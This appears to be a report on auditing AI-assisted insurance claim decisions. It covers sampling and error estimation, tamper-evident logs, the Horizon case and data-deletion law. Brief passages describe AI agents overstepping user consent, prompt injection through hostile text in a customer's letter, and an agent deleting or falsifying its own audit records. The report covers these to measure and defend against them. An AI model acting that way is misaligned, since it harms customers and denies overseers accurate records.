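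Anthropic's November documentation for Cowork, a sister product of Claude Code, describes a fuller log entry that includes the permission mode and the classifier's verdict. The verdict has separate values for an allowed action, a blocked action, a check that gave no usable answer, and a check that could not run or finish. A firm can also record the name of the rule that the classifier matched. The page refers readers to Claude Code's documentation for details of these values, so Claude Code probably records them by now. Cowork exports nothing until an administrator sets up a destination, so someone has to decide in advance to keep a trail.

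Responsibility for the classifier's rules is also divided. Anthropic lets both the organisation and the individual developer add entries in ordinary language, and the software combines them. The same action may therefore go ahead for one developer but not for another. An audit trail for this kind of system has to record the combined rules in force at each release and who wrote each entry.

### How often users and the classifier miss something

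Anthropic reported in August that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, up from 93% in the earlier engineering post. Most requests are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't show that users are careless. To check whether they are, Anthropic commissioned a test with 1,053 paid testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran. This is the same method as planting errors in a reviewer's queue.

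The testers caught 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 that testers had approved, testers caught six that auto mode allowed, and 110 got past both. The testers' catch rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were working in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, so people guarding their own files might do better. Even so, a catch rate this low is a strong reason not to treat a click on "Yes" as proof of review.

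Anthropic has published several error rates for the classifier, and they vary widely with the test:

| Test | Number of cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands from the study of paid testers | 1,053 | Missed 11% |

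The first three rows come from the engineering post and the last from the August announcement, so they may describe different versions of the classifier. The 17% is the most worrying figure because it concerns real actions by an agent that was trying to help. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but interpreted the user's consent too broadly. Asking the agent to clean up a proposed code change, for instance, does not authorise it to overwrite the project's history.

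Part of the 17% also results from a choice. The classifier's first stage, a quick filter, missed only 6.6% of these actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding a slower second stage, which re-examines what the first one flagged, cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. Anthropic accepted this because an agent that stops constantly is of little use, but an organisation that makes such a trade should record it as an approval with an owner and a rationale.

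With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. A bigger problem is that the test included only actions that an employee had denied or somebody had flagged later, so it left out harmful actions that nobody noticed. Selection also weakens Anthropic's comparison of real sessions. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share data, and users may choose different modes for different work. A model graded the harm, and Anthropic did not report having people check the grades.

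Users rejected 3% of requests to approve single actions but 39% of the plans that the agent presented before starting work. This suggests that people engage more with a few large decisions than with hundreds of small ones, though it doesn't prove that they judge plans better, since they may reject them for reasons of taste. It favours carefully approving routing rules over quickly approving every claim.

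### How many unreviewed claims to check

None of those test sets can give the error rate in ordinary use. To measure it, people have to check a random sample of the decisions that went out. At the claims desk, this sampling audit draws from the 8,000 claims a day that skip review.

Suppose a share *p* of these claims is wrong. The chance that one randomly chosen claim is right is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* of them are all right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the desk wants to see at least one error with confidence *c*, it needs that chance to be no more than 1 − *c*. Solving for *n* gives

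*n* = ln(1 − *c*) / ln(1 − *p*)

rounded up to a whole claim. At 95% confidence the results are:

| Error rate | Claims to check | Time at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 3 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 15 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 150 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1,498 hours |

Each tenfold drop in the error rate requires about ten times as much checking. At an error rate of 0.1%, the audit would take longer than the 100 hours the desk spends on reviews before dispatch, although the desk could spread it over several days. The formula slightly overstates the work when the sample is a large share of the claims, because auditors don't check the same claim twice. If exactly eight of the 8,000 claims are wrong, about 2,500 checks are enough.

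The desk can use the same equation when an audit finds no errors. It sets (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solves for *p*, which comes to about 3/*n* when *n* is large. After 400 claims without an error, the desk can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.75%. The day's 8,000 decisions could still include up to 60 wrong ones.

The 3/*n* rule can give too low a bound when trials are not independent, as in a test of Claude Code. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios in which hostile text tries to redirect the agent, and ran each ten times. Anthropic reported that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against its newer models in auto mode. Taking *n* as 720 puts the upper bound at about 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario are likely to turn out alike. If they always do, there are only 72 independent trials and the bound is about 4%. Either bound applies only to attacks like the ones in the test.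 The claims desk would make the same mistake if it treated 400 sampled claims as independent when 50 of them came from one storm in one town.

### Why reviewed claims cannot stand in for the rest

The desk already has people checking 2,000 claims a day, but the routing rule selects those claims for being expensive or suspicious. Other claims may go wrong at a different rate and for different reasons, so a second set of checks is worth paying for.

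Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using bail as their main example. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases that person, so the known outcomes all come from people whom judges thought safe enough to release. The judges may also have relied on something missing from the data, such as a defendant's manner in court. A prediction tool that does well when tested on those outcomes may therefore not work equally well on the defendants who stayed in jail.

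At the claims desk, the known answers come from claims that somebody chose to review, which may differ from the rest. Adjusting for recorded differences such as the amount doesn't fully solve this problem. If clerks review some claims because a letter seems odd to them, those claims differ from the others in a way that no field records. Complaints are also a selected group, since many people who receive a wrong decision never complain.

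The error rate among reviewed claims could be higher or lower than the rate among the rest. It could be higher because large claims are often complicated. But if the model misreads a clause that matters mainly in small claims, reviewers will rarely see the mistake.

The insurer is in a better position than the court because it can still find the right answer for most claims that skipped review. But it needs to choose at random which claims to check. An auditor who picks "a good mix" will avoid long files without meaning to, and swapping a difficult claim for an easier one also biases the sample.

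### Estimating errors across both modes

On another invented day, reviewers find that 200 of the 2,000 proposals they see are wrong. The desk also draws a random 400 of the 8,000 unreviewed claims, and auditors find four wrong decisions among them. Adding the two groups together gives 204 errors in 2,400 claims, or 8.5%. This is far too high, because the desk checked every claim in the reviewed group, where errors were common, but only one in twenty in the unreviewed group, where they were rare.

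The remedy is to count each claim according to how likely it was to get checked. An unreviewed claim had a probability of 400/8,000, or 1 in 20, so each one in the sample stands for 20 claims. A reviewed claim was certain to get a check, so it stands only for itself:

| Group | Claims | Checked | Errors found | Weight | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed before dispatch | 2,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 1 | 200 |
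| Dispatched without review | 8,000 | 400 | 4 | 20 | 80 |
| All | 10,000 | 2,400 | 204 | | 280 |

The estimate is 280 errors in 10,000 claims, or 2.8%. This method is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which estimates the total by adding 1/π for each error found, where π is the probability that the desk would check the claim with that error.

Four errors in a sample of 400 give only a rough estimate of the error rate. The 95% interval runs from about 0.27% to 2.5%, or between 22 and 203 wrong decisions among the 8,000. The reviewed group adds no sampling uncertainty, because the desk checked all of it. The overall rate therefore lies between about 2.2% and 4.0%.

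The risk director accepted an error rate of up to 2% for unreviewed decisions. The estimate for that group is 1%, but its interval reaches 2.5%, so the desk can't yet say that it is within the limit. If auditors find 20 errors in 2,000 claims sampled over five such days, the estimate is still 1%, but the interval narrows to about 0.6% to 1.5%, and the desk can reasonably say that it has met the limit. Checking the daily sample of 400 claims takes about three auditors a total of 20 hours.

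The 2.8% measures how often the AI system proposed a wrong decision, and the share of customers who received one may be lower. If reviewers corrected all 200 errors before dispatch, only the 80 or so in the unreviewed group reached customers, which is 0.8% of all claims. An insurer that reports either figure should state which one it is.

Both figures assume that the people checking notice every mistake. At the 75% catch rate from the planted-error test, the true number of wrong proposals would be about 373 rather than 280. If the desk also planted errors in the audit sample, it would have a basis for this correction. Auditors may also do better if they decide each claim from the file before they see the model's decision.

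After the decision on an unreviewed claim is final, the software should draw a random number to decide whether the claim will be checked. It should store the probability of selection, the result of the draw and the version of the sampling rule. Without the recorded probability, nobody can weight the errors correctly later. If the desk checked 5% of claims in March and 2% in June, an error found in March represents 20 claims and an error found in June represents 50.

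Storing the probability for claims that the draw did not select also helps auditors detect missing results. The probabilities for the day's 8,000 claims add up to 400, so if the trail contains only 360 audit results, about 40 are probably missing, and those might be the difficult ones. Each audit result goes into a new entry with the auditor's name, the material they saw and their verdict. The field for human review before dispatch still contains "none", because the later check doesn't change how the claim went out.

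### Checking risky claims more often

A simple random sample spends most of its time on routine claims. The desk can instead divide the 8,000 by risk and check the riskier part more heavily. Suppose 1,000 of the claims are declines or payments to a new bank account, and the other 7,000 are routine payments. Auditors check 200 from each group and again find four errors:

| Group | Claims | Checked | Weight | Errors found | Estimated errors |
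|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier | 1,000 | 200 | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Routine | 7,000 | 200 | 35 | 1 | 35 |

The estimate is 50 wrong decisions. Someone who had lost the sampling probabilities and weighted all four errors by 20 would get 80. The audit now checks one in five of the riskier claims instead of one in twenty. But it checks a smaller share of the routine claims, so the estimate for that group is less reliable, and a second error there would have raised the total by 35.

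Every claim needs some chance of selection. If the desk stopped sampling routine payments because they never seemed to go wrong, it would have no way to learn that errors had begun, and no weighting can correct for a selection probability of zero. Checks made for other reasons, such as a complaint or a colleague's tip, are worth doing, but the record should mark them as targeted and the estimate should exclude them.

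Sampling is likely to miss very rare errors, however the desk arranges it. Suppose that once a day, the system sends a letter containing one customer's medical details to another. A random daily sample of 400 out of 8,000 has a 5% chance of including that letter, and after twenty working days there is still about a one in three chance that no auditor has seen one. If the mistake happens once a month, the sample will include one about every 400 working days.

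The desk has to prevent harm of this kind before dispatch. Software can compare the names and policy numbers in every letter with the claim's own record, which costs almost nothing per claim. If no reliable check exists for a type of decision, a person should review those decisions before dispatch. Anthropic similarly says that auto mode is no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The audit can measure harm in pounds as well as in errors by multiplying each error's weight by the amount the customer lost. This is useful because 80 wrong payments of £10 matter less than five wrongly declined claims of £4,000.

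### Using an AI grader

A second AI system could grade all 8,000 unreviewed claims within the day, but it would make mistakes too. People still have to review the small sample of claims to measure the grader's error rate.

Suppose a grader flags 200 of the 8,000 decisions as wrong and passes the other 7,800. Auditors check all 200 flagged decisions and find that 50 are wrong. They then check a random 200 of the passed decisions and find one error. Because they sampled one in 39 of the passed decisions, they estimate that the grader missed 39 errors, for a total of 89.

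The auditors checked 400 claims, as before, but found 51 wrong decisions that the desk can correct, up from four. This is a large practical gain, but the estimate is no more certain. Finding one error in 200 claims is consistent with anywhere from one to about 215 wrong decisions among the 7,800, so the desk still knows little about what its grader misses.

Firms are most likely to skip the check on passed claims, because it is dull and nearly always finds nothing. If auditors checked only the flagged claims, they would know that a quarter of the flags were right but not how many errors the grader had missed. This is the selective labels problem again, because the grader's flags would determine which claims people see.

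Using the same model for the decision and the grade makes the problem worse, because a model that misreads clause 7 when deciding will probably misread it again when grading. A different model is better but may share some of the same weaknesses. The desk should record the grader's version and prompt with each grade, and repeat the human check whenever either changes. It should never record a model's grade as a human review.

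### What one error must set off

In the first sample, auditors found four wrong decisions, which suggests about 80 in total. If the desk corrects only those four, roughly 76 customers will still have a wrong answer, and more will get one tomorrow. Each error found in a sample should therefore prompt a search for others like it.

Suppose one of the four is a declined £900 claim for a flooded hallway, and the auditor thinks that the model misapplied clause 7. The desk can proceed in this order:

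1. The auditor adds an entry that links the error to the original decision record.
2. The claims manager suspends the part of the routing rule that released the claim, so similar claims go to reviewers from then on.
3. An analyst searches for every claim released under the same version of the rule since it came into force, and puts those that cite clause 7 first.
4. Reviewers check these claims, or a random sample if there are too many, and correct the wrong ones.
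5. The manager records how many claims the search found, how many were wrong, and who decided to restore the rule or change it.

The search should begin with all claims decided under the rule because nobody knows the cause yet. The fault could lie in the clause, the prompt, the model or the document search, and an investigation has to find out which. If a new prompt was the cause, starting with only the flood claims that cite clause 7 would miss other affected claims. The analyst can use the versions in each record to widen or narrow the search in minutes.

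If the search turns up 3,000 claims, checking them all takes 150 hours. The desk might check a random 300 first. If none of those is wrong, it can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the 3,000 are wrong, which could still mean 30 people with a wrong decision. Whether that is acceptable depends on what those people lost, and the person who decides to stop checking should sign that decision as a separate approval.

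The faulty flood rule wrongly declines 300 claims a day, and about 240 of them skip review. A random sample of 400 would contain about 12 of those 240 on the first day. The desk could then find the rest within a day or two, when the rule had affected a few hundred customers instead of several thousand.

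## Protecting records against alteration, gaps and needless exposure

The search for other wrongly declined claims works only if the records are complete and unaltered. At the invented claims desk, a manager with access to the database could alter a record to hide a mistake, and a software fault could leave a record out. The records also contain customers' photographs, letters and bank details, so the desk has to keep them away from thieves and curious staff.

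### How a hash chain exposes a changed record

Nian and colleagues grade the protection of an audit trail on four levels. At the lowest, anyone with access can change an entry undetected. An append-only log stops people from deleting or reordering entries. A hash-chained log links each entry to the one before, and a signed log also carries digital signatures that outsiders can check. Only two of the approaches they surveyed offered any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection.

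A hash is another name for a digital fingerprint. In a hash chain, the software computes each record's hash from the record itself and the previous hash:

*h*(*i*) = *H*(*h*(*i* − 1), *r*(*i*))

Here *r*(*i*) is record number *i*, *H* is the hash function, and *h*(*i*) is the hash stored with the record. Each hash depends on the one before it, back to the start, so the day's last hash depends on every record.

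Suppose for simplicity that each of the day's 10,000 claims has one record, and that the wrongly declined claim for the flooded hallway is number 6,120. It went out without review. When the claimant complains, a manager changes the review field from "none" to "yes". An auditor then recomputes the chain from the first record, and the result depends on how much else the manager has rewritten:

| What the manager rewrites | What the auditor finds |
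|---|---|
| Record 6,120 only | The record doesn't produce the hash stored with it |
| Record 6,120 and its hash | The hash stored with record 6,121 is wrong |
| Record 6,120 and every hash from there to 10,000 | The hashes all fit, but the signatures fail |
| The same, with new signatures from the desk's own key | Nothing in the trail is wrong |

A computer can recompute those hashes in a few seconds, so a chain on its own catches only careless tampering. Signatures make tampering harder to hide. The signing software holds a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder signed exactly this text. A manager without the secret key can rebuild the hashes but can't sign them.

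The insurer holds the signing key, so it could alter its records and sign the false version. Nian and colleagues' scale ends with signatures, which they say let a third party verify the records without relying on the original system, but that is true only if the insurer can't re-sign records it has altered.

### Why someone outside must hold the latest hash

In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) assume that nobody can trust the keeper of a log, even though the keeper builds and signs it. In their design, every new entry produces a signed commitment, a hash that fixes the whole log up to that point. The program that sent the entry must immediately pass the commitment to outside auditors.

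The desk could send its latest hash to an accounting firm every evening. With the common SHA-256 function, the hash is 64 characters long, and the firm can't read any claim from it. If the manager rebuilds Monday's chain on Thursday, its final hash will differ from the one the firm received on Monday. The manager can't avoid this, because nobody knows a practical way to find a false record with the same hash.

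The outside copy protects a record only after the desk has sent the hash that covers it. If the hash goes out at 6 p.m., the manager can alter a morning record at 3 p.m., rebuild the chain, and send a hash that fits the false version. Sending the hash every ten minutes would leave much less time for this. With that schedule, an intruder who takes over the logging machine at noon can invent everything it records afterwards, but can't change the morning's records without contradicting the hashes already sent.

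Someone also has to make the comparison. Crosby and Wallach point out that if the keeper knows nobody will ever check a commitment, it can tamper freely with the records that commitment covers. Auditors can choose commitments to check at random, as long as each has some chance of being chosen. If several auditors hold hashes, they should compare them, because a dishonest insurer could keep two versions of the trail and show each auditor a different one. Publishing the hash, for example in a newspaper, gives everyone the same hash.

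### Proving that one record is in the trail

Hash chains are awkward when an outsider wants to check only one record. To confirm that the hallway claim is in the chain that ends in the lodged hash, the claimant's adviser would need all 3,880 later records, or at least their fingerprints if the desk built the chain from those. Those records belong to other customers, and the checking takes more work as the trail gets longer.

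A Merkle tree solves this by combining the records' hashes into one. The software hashes each record, hashes each pair of neighbouring hashes together, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, called the root, remains. In a tree of four records, A, B, C and D, the adviser can prove that C is present by supplying D's hash and the combined hash of A and B. Hashing C and combining the result with D's hash gives the combined hash of C and D, and combining that with the hash of A and B gives the root. If this matches the root that the accounting firm holds, C was in the tree.

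Each doubling of the number of records adds one hash to the proof. For 10,000 records, 14 hashes are enough, because 2¹³ is 8,192 and 2¹⁴ is 16,384. At 32 bytes each, they total 448 bytes. In Crosby and Wallach's prototype, a proof for one of 80 million events took about 3 kilobytes, while a hash chain might need 800 megabytes. The prototype could add and sign 1,750 events a second, so the desk's 10,000 records would take about six seconds.

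*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, an experimental internet protocol by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes the best-known use of these trees. Companies called certification authorities issue the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, and a wrongly issued certificate could let an impostor pose as a bank. The protocol puts certificates in public logs, where the bank can look for any it didn't request. The logs make it likely that someone will notice a bad certificate, though they don't stop an authority from issuing one.

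Two features of certificate logs would be useful at a claims desk. The first is a consistency proof, which shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order. An auditor who holds Monday's root hash could use at most 16 hashes to check that Tuesday's tree of 20,000 records extends Monday's. The second is a signed receipt that the log issues for each certificate it accepts. Anyone with a receipt can later demand proof that the certificate is in the log, and failure to provide that proof is evidence against the log. If the insurer put a similar receipt in each decision letter, a claimant could use it to expose a missing record.

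Few claimants would ever use a receipt, although an ombudsman or consumer group could collect receipts and test them together. The protocol also allows a dishonest log operator to show different clients different contents. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this problem but leave the remedy out of their document.

### Keeping the records from being destroyed

All these methods detect changes but don't prevent them. If the manager deletes the entire database, the lodged hash proves that records once existed but can't restore them. The desk therefore needs copies under separate control, preferably in write-once storage. This storage accepts new data but prevents anyone from changing or deleting it, permanently or until a set date.

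Crosby and Wallach's tree suits write-once storage because completed parts of the tree never change. However, they note in their presentation slides that write-only appliances are secure only if the equipment works correctly. An administrator who can switch off the protection, or a supplier who can reset the clock, may be able to defeat it. Hashes kept elsewhere would reveal this, so write-once storage and outside hashes are worth using together.

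### Finding records that nobody wrote

An audit trail can be incomplete even if its hash chain is intact. Crosby and Wallach's guarantee covers an event only after somebody has inserted it correctly. If the desk sends a letter without creating a record, the chain will still verify.

Sequence numbers reveal some of these gaps. If the desk numbers claims as they arrive and the trail jumps from 7,311 to 7,313, somebody can look for the missing claim. But they don't show when the last 200 records of the day are missing, because the sequence just ends earlier. Sharif's format guards against this with a closing entry that gives the number of records in the session. If a crash stops the agent from writing a record, the agent has to record the gap when it resumes. Both safeguards rely on the software that may have failed, so the desk also needs a count from another source.

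Suppose every decision produces a letter, and all letters leave through a mail gateway run by a different team. If the gateway counts 10,000 letters and the trail contains 9,994 records, either at least six letters went out without a record or the gateway sent some letters twice. Comparing totals is not enough, because six unrecorded letters and six recorded letters that never left would cancel out. The desk has to match the lists claim by claim, using the item identifier.

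It should also count claims at the web form and in the mailroom, because a claim that is lost before it gets an identifier will appear in neither the trail nor the gateway's list, and the customer will be left waiting.

The court case over Horizon, the accounting system in British post offices, shows how reconciliation can go wrong. *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019) describes a mismatch in 2000 over giros, paper vouchers that customers exchanged for cash. If a branch paid one at 4:45 p.m., after the day's vouchers had left by post at 4:30, Horizon counted the payment that day but Girobank, which received the vouchers, did not, and the branch got an error notice. In a separate fault, Horizon put the same £81 deposit in two consecutive daily reports because it arrived in the brief interval between two software steps. A claims desk would have similar trouble with letters sent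 around midnight unless both lists used the same cut-off.

Records can be lost without leaving a gap in the numbering. When an engineer replaced a Horizon counter, the new machine copied the branch's earlier messages from other machines and then continued the numbering. Sometimes it stopped copying too soon. One machine stopped at message 660 and numbered its next message 661, although an older message 661 already existed on another disk. The system could no longer copy the old message because its number was taken. At another branch, three messages lost in this way left the accounts wrong by £3.27. At the claims desk, a central service should issue the numbers, and the storage system should raise an alarm whenever two different records have the same one.

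### Keeping the AI system away from its own trail

An AI system can leave things out of the records it writes and destroy evidence in any it can edit, even if it isn't malicious. An agent asked to free up disk space might delete old records, and hostile text in a customer's letter might cause it to falsely mark a claim as reviewed.

At the invented desk, only the dispatch software writes to the trail, and it takes the time, versions and mode from its own data, not from the model's text. The model has no password or key for writing to the trail and no tool that can reach it. The reasons the model gives could still be false, but the record of what the desk sent doesn't depend on them.

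Sharif's draft is more permissive. It sorts agents into five levels of trust by how well others can verify their identity. On the two lowest levels, an agent may write its own records and should declare this at the start of the session. From the third level up, a separate component should write the records and sign them with its own key. Sharif is too optimistic in arguing that such a component has no incentive to leave anything out, because the insurer usually runs both programs and may be embarrassed by what the AI system did. Separating the two protects the trail from the AI system, but the insurer's own staff could still alter it unless someone outside the company holds the hashes.

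### When insiders could change the evidence

The Horizon case shows how much harm an organisation can do when it treats a badly protected record as proof. Horizon was conventional software with no AI. The Post Office introduced it in 2000, and the company that became part of Fujitsu built and ran it. Subpostmasters, who ran branches under contract, found unexplained shortfalls in their accounts. The Post Office blamed the shortfalls on their carelessness or dishonesty, demanded money, and dismissed or prosecuted some of them.

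The system had two sets of data. Fujitsu kept the audit store, which recorded what happened at the counter, down to the keystrokes, and which nobody was supposed to be able to change. The Post Office usually relied on more convenient management data, including data from a system called Credence. In March 2011, a review by the accounting firm Ernst & Young found that several users, some on generic accounts, could create and amend Credence reports without a documented request, test or approval, including some reports that might serve as audit evidence. A supplier's developers could also make uncontrolled changes to the live system, including its data.

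In October 2012, a customer paid a £76.09 phone bill at a branch in Lepton. Credence recorded that the subpostmaster had reversed the payment, and he paid the Post Office that amount. He denied making the reversal and hired a forensic accountant. A Fujitsu engineer checked the audit store, which showed that the subpostmaster had not made the reversal. Fraser observed that if the subpostmaster hadn't pursued the matter, the Post Office would have kept money it wasn't entitled to.

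This case shows only that Credence's data were wrong and that the better record could settle the dispute, not that anyone had falsified the data. Fraser found no good reason for the Post Office's reluctance to use the audit store when it was suspending, dismissing or prosecuting people. Fujitsu charged for requests above an annual allowance, apparently hundreds of pounds each, and internal documents suggested that the cost discouraged some requests. The insurer could easily repeat this mistake by keeping an excellent trail but requiring its complaints staff to get a manager's approval and wait a week to consult it.

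The Post Office also dismissed contrary evidence because it was confident in Horizon. Latif, a subpostmaster, testified that he had moved £2,000 between two terminals and the money had disappeared from the system. The Post Office had trusted him to train others, yet its witness essentially replied that this couldn't have happened if he had followed the right steps. Fraser accepted Latif's account and called the Post Office's approach "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat". Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), who represented the subpostmasters, report in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* that the court ruled in their clients' favour.

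Better protection for Credence would not have solved everything, because Horizon had many bugs and a secure store preserves wrong figures as well as right ones. If a claimant says a letter never came but the trail marks it "sent", the insurer should treat that entry as one piece of evidence and also check the mail gateway's records.

### Who may read the trail

Limiting who can read the trail is the simplest way to protect the personal data in it. A reviewer needs to see only the claims assigned to them, and an engineer investigating a slow model can usually work without names or photographs. Auditors need to read whole records but have no reason to change them. Nobody should be able to both administer the storage and sign records, because a person with both permissions could replace the trail without anyone else's help.

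Like reviewers, everyone who reads the trail needs a personal login. The desk should log every search and every opened record, with the person, the time and the reason, in a separate trail that readers can't edit. If a clerk opens a neighbour's medical letter, the insurer can then find out from the log. The log is useful only if someone checks it, for example by asking staff each week to explain a random sample of the records they opened.

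### Deleting personal data from a permanent record

Customers may have a right to have their data deleted, and most data should eventually go in any case. But if the desk deletes a record from a hash chain, an auditor can't recompute the next hash and may conclude that someone has tampered with the trail. The desk has three main ways to remove personal data without this problem:

| Method | What remains | Main weaknesses |
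|---|---|---|
| Redaction | The record without the personal details | Remaining details may identify the person; staff can use it to hide mistakes |
| Fingerprints only | Hashes of the data | Guessable data can be recovered by trial; a hash explains nothing |
| A separate key for each person | Encrypted data that nobody can read once the key is gone | Readable copies or copies of the key may survive; losing a key destroys evidence |

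To redact a record, Sharif's draft replaces it with a "tombstone" that keeps the identifier, the time and the link to the previous record, and adds the date and reason for the deletion. The tombstone also stores the deleted record's hash, so the next link in the chain still works. The auditor can see that someone removed a record but has to take the reason on trust. A manager who wanted to hide the hallway claim could delete it and enter "privacy request". The desk should require a second person's approval for each deletion and keep the customer's request as evidence.

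A more selective method hashes each field separately and computes the record's hash from those hashes. The desk can then remove a photograph, keep its hash, and leave the decision, the rule and the times readable and verifiable. Removing the name may not hide the person's identity, though, because in a small village everybody may know whose kitchen flooded on 3 March.

Crosby and Wallach offer a way to check deletions in bulk. Their tree can store a property of each record, such as its date or value, and combine these properties up to the root. If the rule is to keep all records from the past three years, the desk can delete older ones and prove that it deleted none that were recent enough to keep. The desk has to choose the properties when it creates the log. A flag for disputed claims would work badly, because the tree fixes each record's properties when the record is added, and most complaints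 arrive later.

Someone who steals a fingerprint, or hash, of short, predictable data can recover the data by hashing every possible value and looking for a match. A century has only about 36,500 dates, so a computer can test them all as dates of birth in a fraction of a second. It could try all 100 million eight-digit policy numbers in a minute or so. Long letters and photographs are much harder to guess, but a thief who already has a copy could use the hash to confirm whose claim it belongs to. Sharif's draft states that a fingerprint of the content "cannot be reversed to recover the original data", which is true only in the sense that no formula turns a hash back into the data. The draft also tells organisations to look for personal data "even in hashed form" when someone asks for deletion.

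The remedy is to add a long random number to each piece of data before hashing it, and to store that number separately. A thief who doesn't have the number can't test guesses about the data, and once the desk deletes the number, no one else can test them either. This also protects other customers when a claimant receives a Merkle proof, since the first hash in the proof is usually the hash of another customer's record.

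The desk still needs the documents for as long as it may have to explain the decision, because it cannot do that from a fingerprint alone, even a secure one.

The third method fits a permanent trail best. The desk encrypts each customer's data with a separate key and builds the hash chain from the encrypted text. To delete the data, it destroys the key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including those in backups and write-once storage. The chain stays intact because the encrypted text hasn't changed.

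This works only if every copy of the key is gone and no readable copy of the data survives elsewhere. A backup might contain the key, and a reviewer might have emailed a photograph to the plumber. In *Vanish*, a paper on self-destructing data, Geambasu, Kohno and colleagues (2009) note that web services copy and archive personal data, often without people's knowledge or control. Some records concern several people. If the driver in a car claim asks for deletion, destroying the driver's key could remove evidence that the injured passenger needs. The desk could give each person's details a separate key within the same record, although a photograph showing both people would still be a problem.

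Keys also create ways to lose evidence. A fault in the key store could make a year of claims unreadable, and a dishonest manager could find it easier to hide the destruction of one key than of a whole file. The desk should apply the same two-person rule to destroying keys as to redaction, and record each destruction in the trail.

### When a court overrides deletion

Scheduled deletion has to stop when somebody may need the data. In the summer of 2000, a subpostmaster reported a problem that left a discrepancy of £323.32. The call took about two and a half weeks to reach the right team, and by then the system had archived the branch's messages. Fujitsu asked the subpostmaster for more information, and the investigation seems to have ended there. If a complaint to the claims desk immediately put a hold on the record and its key, the evidence would still exist when an investigator became available.

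A hold can also be far too broad. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted access to ChatGPT's output. At a hearing in January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to keep everything, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the conversations that users wanted to delete. OpenAI objected that users had asked for deletion and that many privacy laws provided for such requests. By May, OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would preserve the data without an order.

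On 13 May, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output logs it would otherwise delete. The order explicitly covered data that users had asked OpenAI to delete or that privacy laws might require it to delete. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported that a district judge upheld the order on 26 June. He found it permissible to infer that some users would want to delete conversations because they were using the chatbot to infringe copyright.

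OpenAI's duty to save new data ended on 26 September, after about four and a half months, under an agreement that the court approved in October. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) required OpenAI to keep the logs it had already saved, except those from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to continue saving logs from accounts linked to website domains that the news organisations had identified, wherever the users were. OpenAI could therefore still have a conversation that someone outside those European countries had deleted in June, even after the duty to save new data ended.

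The lawsuit later involved other logs too. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported in March that Wang had told OpenAI to hand over 88 million output logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected books and articles. The article did not specify whether users had tried to delete any of these logs.

If an insurer's claims desk can find and hold every claim decided under one version of the flood rule, it can offer that as a realistic alternative when a claimant's lawyer asks for everything. The court may still make a broad order. The insurer should also tell customers that a legal dispute may delay deletion. Collecting fewer details limits what a court can order it to preserve.

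## Legal duties in each mode, and public systems that label decisions

Some legal duties apply only when no person took part in a decision, while others apply to every decision. An insurer therefore needs to know in which mode each claim was sent out, and it may have to prove this to a regulator or a court. The modes at the invented claims desk don't match the legal categories exactly, because they depend only on whether a person approved the claim before dispatch, while the legal categories may also depend on what that person contributed.

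### Europe's rule on purely automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects for a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), treated the article as a prohibition in principle in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about credit scores. A firm can therefore break it even if the customer never objects. A firm may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the firm relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

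Suppose the invented insurer also sells policies in Ireland, where the GDPR applies, and declines the flooded kitchen claim there. In the £3,900 version of the claim, nobody looked at the file before the letter went out. Losing that amount probably counts as a significant effect, so the insurer needs one of Article 22's three exceptions and must offer the safeguards that go with it. In the £6,200 version, a reviewer studied the photographs and phoned the plumber, so the decision was not solely automated and Article 22 does not apply.

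The GDPR also requires firms to be able to show that they process personal data lawfully. If the desk lost review event R-903, the decision on the £6,200 claim would look automated, and the insurer would have little evidence that a person had reviewed it.

### When a supplier's score is the decision

A decision can still fall under Article 22 when a person is involved at the end of the process. In the credit-score case, a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held, it told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

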